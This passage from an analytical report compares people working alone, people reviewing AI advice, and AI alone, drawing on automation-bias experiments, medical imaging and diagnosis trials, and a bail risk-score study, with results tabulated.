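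Suppose the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice add up to 28 points, twice the gap in the trial. If right advice adds 14 points and wrong advice subtracts 14, the AI can be wrong in half of all cases before it does harm on average. If right advice adds only 3 points and wrong advice subtracts 25, the limit is about 11%, and the trial's result is compatible with either split.

### Wrong advice from people and from machines

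One possible objection to the trial is that wrong information from any source might have the same effect. Physicians might do just as badly after reading the same errors in a colleague's notes, which would mean the trial measured something broader than a tendency to trust machines.

The military experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* gives this objection some support. It compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university. Participants judged from three visible features whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Both groups changed their answers about as often for the AI as for the analyst, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Differences between the kinds of advice were significant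 in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the civilians were drawn, so the source may matter a little.

The objection that people follow wrong advice from any source casts doubt on the name "automation bias" more than on the case for exclusion. Even if it is correct, keeping a faulty AI away from people still removes one source of wrong advice. But people who work without AI consult colleagues, websites and reference books, which can also be wrong. An institution that excludes AI because its staff follow wrong advice should check how often these other sources are wrong.

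The cadets were harder to mislead than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where all three features were visible, civilians switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. The AI was wrong in only about half of those trials, so the rates were about 18% and 8% of the trials with wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds. The civilians identified 52%, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar.

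Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to accuracy, although the cadets' response would be sensible if such descriptions were reliable. An institution that assures its reviewers that a system is well tested may make them easier to mislead when it fails.

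The experiment's rejection rate for correct advice, about 45% of trials in both groups, suggests a strong aversion to AI but is probably far too high. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with a correct first answer. People who kept their answers in those rounds did not reject the advice.

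### An experiment in which exclusion did best

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, included a group without AI. In the last of their three experiments, 243 online participants sorted 60 images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the samples correctly and got the other ten wrong, all of them samples in which 60% of the cells were dark. Some participants worked without the labels, some had them, and some had them along with a warning that AI can make errors. Averaging the results across the types of sample gives these error rates:

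| Who decides | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 4% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| People with AI | 35% | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| People with AI and a warning | 32% | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 16.7% |

Excluding the AI produced the fewest errors in this experiment, half as many as human review of its labels and a fifth as many as the AI alone. Correct labels raised people's accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points, and wrong labels lowered it by 31. Showing the labels would therefore have helped only if the AI had been wrong in less than about 7% of cases, and it was wrong in nearly 17%.

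The task favoured excluding the AI because people could do it almost perfectly alone, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy far more than correct advice could raise it. No hospital would knowingly buy an AI that, like this one, makes five times as many errors as its staff. Still, in the pooled experiments, people who were better than the AI usually improved with its help, whereas here they did worse. The AI's errors were all on one type of sample that people classified well by themselves, yet people accepted the wrong label about a third of the time, even though the picture in front of them contradicted it.

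The harm continued after the AI was switched off, when all participants sorted another 25 samples without help. On the type that the AI had mislabelled, people who had used it without a warning were wrong 24% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. After an institution withdraws a faulty AI, its staff may keep making the AI's mistakes for a while.

### Physicians who could have discovered the error

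Professionals may be harder to mislead than online volunteers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 223 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The drug actually worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

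| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The effective drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. Physicians left about ten more patients untreated among the 30 labeled "low sensitivity" than among the 30 labeled "highly sensitive", which would have meant about five fewer recoveries. Physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels any more closely than those who doubted it.

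In the pooled experiments, people who learned afterwards which answers had been right tended to use AI better. The physicians in these two experiments learned what happened to their patients, but nobody told them whether the AI had been right. They would have had to work this out by comparing recoveries across the two labels, and their own treatment decisions limited what they could see. Feedback in medical practice is often this indirect, so it may help reviewers less than it does in experiments that mark each answer right or wrong.

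The physicians' mistake was also partly reasonable. A typical physician gave the effective drug to about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. In groups that small, chance alone often makes recovery rates differ by 10 percentage points or more, so a physician who began by trusting the labels lacked strong evidence against them. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar and no other information is available.

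The physicians' belief in a useless drug cannot be attributed entirely to the AI. Since 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, many physicians might have believed it worked even without labels. No group worked without labels, so only the difference of about 20 points between the two ratings can count as the AI's effect.

### Warning people about errors

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, but Vicente and Matute's results on warnings are inconsistent. In their first experiment, 175 students sorted similar samples. Students told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the mislabelled samples. The rate was 20% for students told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for those told neither. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the later part of the task. In the second experiment, a general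 warning about AI errors cut the rate from roughly 30% to 17%.

In the third, the same general warning cut it only from 35% to 32%. The warning did seem to limit the lasting damage, but an institution needs reviewers to catch errors while the AI is on. After the AI was off, people who had seen the warning made errors on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for people who had not.

More than 80% of the people who used the AI in the third experiment noticed that it made errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, slightly above the true figure. Like the students in Skitka's simulator, they followed the aid even though they knew it was sometimes wrong, so the main problem was not that people were unaware of its errors.

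### Judging before seeing the advice

A stronger remedy requires people to record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement. An answer counted as correct only if both the plan and the reason matched an expert panel's choices.

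| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first, then saw advice | 65% | 54% |
| Saw advice first | 66% | 37% |

Trainees who saw the advice first copied both parts of the wrong recommendation 47% of the time, compared with 26% for those who judged first. A third group worked without AI, and Yan's odds ratios comparing this group with the others imply that it got roughly half of the answers right. Wrong advice therefore did clear harm when it came first but no measurable harm when it came second. Correct advice helped in both orders.

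On these rough figures, the break-even error rate for advice shown first would be a little over 50%, compared with 7% in the tissue experiment. Good advice could help the trainees much more because they found the task hard.

Judging the case before seeing the AI's advice has the best evidence of the remedies tested here. In theory, it should help because reviewers can compare the advice with their own judgement, and they have already looked for problems before learning whether the AI flagged any. The Korean radiologists who dismissed most of the AI's false alarms had also recorded a judgement before seeing its output. But judging first may make people cling to their own mistakes. When the advice was right, scores hardly differed between people who judged before seeing it and those who judged after, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a sizeable loss from judging first. The procedure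 also takes longer, and a reviewer in a hurry can enter a placeholder answer and wait for the AI's.

### Hiding advice that is likely to be wrong

Selective withholding combines review with exclusion by showing people the AI's output except where it is likely to mislead them. Designers usually estimate its benefit by assuming that people who see no output decide as they would if the AI did not exist. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

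The clinicians read written cases, based on real hospital records, of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. The condition has three common causes, which can occur in any combination: pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, treated with steroids. An AI gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. The errors were the model's own, but the researchers chose cases so that clinicians would encounter them often. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one prediction likely to be wrong. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions likely to be wrong.

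These are the results for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was bad:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the bad prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With the bad prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Overall accuracy was 55% with the predictions hidden and 62% with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm in this condition than giving an unnecessary one, so hiding the predictions may be worse for patients than it looks from overall accuracy.

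A clinician who saw "pneumonia: likely" and no score for heart failure may have taken the missing score to mean that the heart was fine, although all of the clinicians in this group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean that. Or the visible scores may have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and colleagues (2022), in which the AI showed either its whole output or none of it, and withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. An institution that withholds advice might therefore do better to hide all of the AI's conclusions about the case, though the experiment with clinicians did not test that.

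Experience with decision-support software may also help. Among clinicians who had used it before, missed treatments rose by 2 points when the AI withheld its prediction, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the experienced users were older and more often physicians, and the study was not designed to compare these groups.

The hiding rule was much better than a real one could be because it was built from the known diagnoses. Only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A system in real use has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, so it will hide more correct advice and show more wrong advice. On the other hand, everyone worked without AI first, so tiredness may account for some of the later errors.

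So even a nearly perfect filter did not bring accuracy back to the level of clinicians who had no AI. This doesn't show that exclusion is better overall, because the table leaves out the predictions that were mostly right. The model was mostly wrong on 28 of its 135 predictions and mostly right on 107. If no predictions were hidden, the mostly right ones would have to raise accuracy by a little over 3 points on average to make up for the 12 points lost on the mostly wrong ones.

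### Explaining the advice

The pooled experiments found no significant benefit from explanations, but most of them predate the leading language models, which can set out their reasoning in plain language. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz. Some worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with the model's own mistakes left in. The change in accuracy is relative to radiologists without AI:

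| Format | Model's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, briefly justified | 65% for the first | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

A range in the last column means the rate depended on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

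Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the model's reasoning as with a bare answer (last column), which does not support Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. More of the gain probably came from accepting correct diagnoses, and some may have come from better advice, since the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning format still did better after a statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but it gave no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format.

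The ranked list did worst, even though doctors learn to compare possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Some radiologists who agreed with its wrong first choice may have reached the same diagnosis unaided. Even so, an institution that asks its AI for alternatives should not assume that reviewers will weigh them. Explanations may make advice more useful, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on them as protection against wrong advice.

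### What planted errors cannot show

Experimenters need many errors to get a reliable count from a short session. Wrong advice made up 30% of Dratsch's test suggestions and half of Yan's recommendations, and Qazi's treatment group got it in half of its cases. Frequent errors may make people suspicious and lead them to check more, so experiments could understate the harm that a rare error does to someone who has stopped checking. The experiments could also overstate the harm, because some participants had reason to trust the advice. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten perfect suggestions in a row, and the physicians in Vinas's experiments had no reason to suspect that a classification was useless by design.

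The errors may also differ from those real systems make. Yan's expert panel rated how plausible and how misleading each wrong recommendation was, and Yan rewrote those that scored too low. Real systems make some errors that are just as persuasive, but also obvious ones that a reviewer would reject at once. Many real errors fall on difficult cases, where wrong advice does less harm. Most of these experiments also test only whether people accept a wrong answer. The West Point researchers, for example, could not measure what people miss when an AI raises no alert.

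Above all, experiments with planted errors don't measure how often a real system is wrong. If the AI in the tissue experiment had erred in 3% of cases instead of 17%, and people had reacted to each label in the same way, it would have raised their accuracy by about one point instead of lowering it by three, which would have been an argument for review. GPT-4's error rate on a journal's quiz cases, which editors choose because they are instructive, doesn't predict its error rate on a hospital's daily scans, and newer models will have different rates. To measure a system's error rate on its own cases, an institution has to run the system on a representative sample of them, have people establish the right answers without seeing the output, and count the errors.

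## Trials of doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone

Trials in which the AI makes its own mistakes at its own rate show its net effect better than experiments with planted errors. Medicine has many such trials, and their results depend on the kind of task. In bounded detection, a doctor looks for one kind of thing in an image, such as a tumour in a mammogram. In open-ended diagnosis, a doctor works out which of many diseases could explain a patient's history, examination and test results. Researchers have tested AI for detection in large trials with real patients. Most of the diagnosis trials below used written cases, and in several of them AI alone outscored doctors using it.

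### How the MASAI trial divided the reading

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, which the radiologists viewed only after reading the scan without them. However, they could see the score from the start, so even their first look was not independent of the AI. For the 1% of scans with the highest risk, they were told to recall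 the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist therefore still read every scan. The trial compared exclusion with two readers per scan against human review with, in most cases, one.

Doctors reviewing AI output did better in a breast screening trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a final count of 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced the reading work by 44%. About 1.5% of healthy women in each group were recalled unnecessarily.

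People who run a screening programme also need to know about the cancers it misses. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, tend to be aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of them per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI passed that test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Those numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that the average improved while the worst errors became more common, as happened among Skitka's students.

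Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The detection rates imply that screening with AI found about 75 more cancers. Since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer early helps a woman if it would have grown, but otherwise exposes her to needless treatment. The MASAI trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it cannot show how many of the extra cancers would have grown. Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

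The result also comes from one reading centre, where 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years of experience in breast imaging. In the Korean study by Chang and colleagues, AI raised recalls far more among general radiologists than among breast specialists.

As in MASAI, doctors in colonoscopy trials detected more with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious tissue on the live video, and in 40.4% without it. Most of the gain was in small adenomas. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients later got cancer, or how well doctors perform after losing access to the software. Studies of skill loss address the second question.

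### AI in place of a reader

MASAI had no group in which AI decided alone. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study comes closer, because two radiologists and an AI each read the same scans separately. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that together they found 269 cancers among 55,581 women. The two radiologists found 250 of these, one radiologist plus the AI found 261, and the AI alone found 246. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, reports that the AI alone and the AI with one radiologist were both non-inferior to two radiologists. But a consensus meeting of radiologists still decided which of the flagged women to recall. The result for AI alone shows that software can replace the first readers, but provides little evidence on letting it make the decision.

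The Spanish trial that Allegretto covered went further, since no radiologist looked at the scans that the AI passed as normal. Detection and recalls both rose by about 15%, and according to an abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the rise in recalls was too large to pass the trial's non-inferiority test. A scan that the AI passes as normal cannot lead to a recall, so the extra recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read. The increase appeared with ordinary digital mammography, while recalls and detection stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

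An approved AI system can screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. In its main trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also summarises, it examined images of the retina from 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2% of those with the disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, wrongly flagging about one in eleven. These results met the targets that the researchers had agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A wrongly flagged patient can see a specialist, who will probably correct the mistake, but a missed patient may go home reassured. Besides these results, a clinic with an eye specialist on site would need to know how well that specialist does on the same patients.

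### An accurate AI that did not help radiologists

AI does not always help doctors interpret medical images. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays of past patients. In some rounds the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

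The study compared accuracy using AUC, the chance that, given one patient with a condition and one without, a reader rates the first as more likely to have it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. Clinical history, which the AI never had, did reduce their average error by 4%.

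The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they gave a condition a probability near zero, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also improved the judgments of radiologists who had been uncertain, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that nothing was there. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight and treating it as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. In theory, the first mistake only reduces the benefit of the AI, whereas the second, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues modelled, can make decisions worse than they would be without it.

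Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. The best choice was usually either the AI alone or a radiologist who never saw the prediction, and rarely a radiologist with AI. This is the strongest support for exclusion in these trials, but it supports excluding AI from only some cases, and the AI must first run on every case to identify them. The calculation also assumes that radiologists who receive a case because the AI was unsure read it as they would if the AI did not exist. That may not hold, because clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed more treatments when the AI withheld its predictions.

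Two differences could plausibly explain why AI helped in MASAI but not with the chest X-rays. A mark on a mammogram directs the radiologist to a spot they can check, while a probability of 40% gives them nothing to look at. The tasks also differed. Screening involves reading hundreds of normal scans to find a few cancers, so many misses may come from inattention, which a mark can correct, whereas the chest X-rays called for finer judgement about what counts as abnormal. Neither study varied the format of the advice, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered.

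### Radiologists' trust in routine use

Trials are usually too short to show how reviewers change as they get used to an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year 12%.

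The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. We can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Patient mortality did not change even though each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. This is reassuring, but a modest rise in missed or false diagnoses would not show up in mortality. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others accepted nearly all of them. So even in a hospital with a single review policy, some staff may work almost as if the AI were excluded and others almost as if it decided alone.

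### Written cases, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published the best-known early trial of a language model in open-ended diagnosis. Doctors worked through written cases and earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Those with conventional resources scored 74% and those who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, and its lead over both groups is unlikely to be chance.

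Goh's team suspected that doctors lacked skill in prompting the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that structured the exchange. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis. Seventy US doctors tried it on the cases Goh's team had used, with the same scoring scheme. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers, and others answered first.

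| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median 90%) |

Both gains over conventional resources were statistically significant, but the difference between the two workflows and the AI's lead over the doctors who used it were not. The AI's score comes from only 30 responses, so the trial could have missed a real lead of several points. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of the trial, explains that the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's analysis. So part of their rise to 82% may come from having a second look at the case.

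AI use also reduced the number of very low scores, which matters in institutions where severe errors are the main concern. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

On those same two items, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. Answering before seeing the advice protected Yan's trainee teachers, but it may have lowered these doctors' scores. Another possible cause is that doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and it often repeated them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. An AI that repeats the doctor's opinion adds little information and may appear to confirm it. Institutions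 can avoid this by having the AI produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Ninety-seven doctors, most of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Their answers included the correct diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, a significant difference. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

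Doctors in the AI group answered once before seeing GPT-5's suggestion and once after. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, and they corrected only 85. Most of the gap between review and AI alone comes from doctors rejecting correct suggestions. Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appears to include answers where GPT-5 was also right, though, so the risk from a wrong suggestion may be much higher than one in 69.

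Doctors in the AI group got 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of this gap. Doctors may also put less effort into their first answer when they expect a suggestion, which would weaken any review procedure that relies on a first answer.

Qazi and colleagues' experiment with planted errors had no group without AI, but Bentegeac and colleagues also cite another trial by Qazi and colleagues that did. In that trial, doctors trained in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model's help, and doctors without that help scored 42.6%. The planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points in the other experiment. If unaltered advice helped nearly as much there, even the misled physicians may have done better than they would have with no AI. The two trials may differ too much in cases and scoring to be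 sure.

A Harvard-led study compared doctors with o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, on emergency triage scenarios, choosing tests and managing cases. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that the model matched or surpassed well-trained physicians.

### A consultation in which the doctor has to ask

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used spoken consultations instead of written cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients voiced by a language model. The patients answered questions but volunteered no diagnosis. In about half of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

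Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, a statistically significant difference. AI alone did not differ significantly from either, but the margins of error were wide enough that there could still be a large difference.

The assistant also ran during the consultations without AI, where doctors could not see its output. This provides a baseline that most studies of automation bias lack. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for doctors who did not see it. Much of what looks like deference to a wrong AI may be errors that doctors would have made anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

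In the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, AI helped most on the hardest cases, and on the easiest quarter doctors did about 8 points better without it. That would fit Vicente and Matute's experiment, in which people who found the task easy did best without AI. But Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if the doctors without AI had mostly got it right, so if those doctors did well by chance, the case would look easy and AI would look harmful.

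### How often exclusion came out best

| Study | Measure | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | Not tested |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Cancers found, of 269 | 250 | 261 | 246 |
| Chang and colleagues, breast specialists | Cancers found in 24,545 scans | 123 | 140 | 128 |
| Repici and colleagues | Patients with an adenoma found | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |
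| Agarwal and colleagues | Agreement with expert panel | Baseline | No significant change | Better than 78% of radiologists |
| Diabetic eye screening | Diseased patients detected | Not tested | Not tested | 87.2% |
| Goh and colleagues | Points on written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Points on written cases | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
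| Cusacovich and colleagues | Right diagnosis in top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | No significant difference from either |

Doctors alone did not have the best result on the main measure in any of these studies. Seven of the studies tested all three arrangements. Doctors with AI had the highest figure in the two mammography studies, and AI alone was clearly ahead in the experiments by Agarwal, Goh and Bentegeac. The other two showed no clear difference between doctors with AI and AI alone.

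These trials probably make AI look somewhat better than it would in practice. Researchers tend to run trials of systems that have already done well in earlier tests, but an institution may buy one that has not. In the kidney and primary-care trials, the doctors without AI also had no reference works, which put them at a disadvantage compared with doctors working without AI in a clinic. Except for the screening trials, the studies are also too small to measure rare, severe errors.

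### Whether written cases favour the AI

The cases that Goh and Everett used came from real patients, but someone had already gathered the history, examination findings and laboratory results. Everett's doctors pasted this information straight into the AI. In a clinic, a doctor has to decide what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out and separate the relevant details from the rest. Bentegeac and colleagues therefore warn that results on curated cases with a single diagnosis can't justify replacing doctors.

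The doctors in these trials received the same facts as the AI, so the trials were a fair test of reasoning. They did not test the gathering of those facts, which AI still needs someone else to do. Even in the simulated consultations, the AI received only the answers to questions a doctor had chosen to ask, so its score when working alone depended partly on the doctor's skill.

A review by Chen and colleagues (2026), which Bentegeac and colleagues cite, found only 19 randomised trials that used real-world data among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The models outperformed people in a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have tested models much weaker than today's, so the proportion is probably out of date, but newer models still depend on the facts they are given.

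With images, the doctor can be the one with more information. A radiologist and an AI receive the same scan, but Agarwal's radiologists did better when they also had the clinical history, which the AI could not use. The high scores of AI alone on written cases are therefore weak grounds for letting it diagnose patients unsupervised. These scores matter much less when choosing between excluding AI and reviewing its output, because a doctor is there to question the patient either way.

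## Field studies of judges and experiments on legal work

In the medical trials, a biopsy or a panel of specialists usually showed who was right, but courts often have no such check. When judges decide whom to release before trial, the records show only what released defendants did, so a simple count of mistakes includes bad releases but not needless detentions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

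On other legal questions, two competent judges can read the same file and disagree, and no later event shows which of them was right. An error rate for these questions therefore depends on whose answers are counted as correct.

### A randomised trial of bail advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which a judge received the ratings and recommendation in randomly selected cases but not in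 the rest.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 first arrests from this experiment to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. Their counts give these shares:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
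| Judge and score disagreed | 30% | 24% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation a little more often when shown it, but imposed bail at almost the same rate. The decisions did not become measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed bail on someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime.

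The researchers could make this comparison without knowing what the people given bail would have done, because random assignment made the two groups alike. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who then stay out of trouble, and with the score, 620. Both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so the score must have spared about 20 of them an unnecessary bail demand. The researchers can estimate this difference even though they don't know the total number of unnecessary demands in either group.

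The score alone was harder to test because no court decided cases by it alone. In 195 cases the judge, without seeing the score, released someone for whom it recommended bail, and the records show what that person did next. In another 89 the judge demanded bail where the score recommended release, so the researchers could only calculate a best and a worst case. Even so, the score alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary bail, with no clear reduction in new crime. The judge alone did better than the score alone if an unnecessary bail demand is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new crime. Below that ratio the data don't show which did better, and the score wasn't clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

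A longer preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), also gives results for violent crime. On that measure, the judge alone does better even if a violent crime after release is counted as nearly three times as bad as unnecessary bail. This result is not decisive, because only 5% of the cases involved a new violent crime. When the outcome is this rare, almost every bail demand counts as a mistake, so whichever decision-maker demands bail more often will look worse.

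The researchers also calculated when a court should show the judge the recommendation. They found that the court should hide it in the vast majority of cases and show it only for people flagged for violence who also had fairly high scores for missing court and for new crime. This rule would lower the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score. For this judge and this score, exclusion and human review were about equally accurate, and both looked better than AI alone if avoiding unnecessary bail is given substantial weight.

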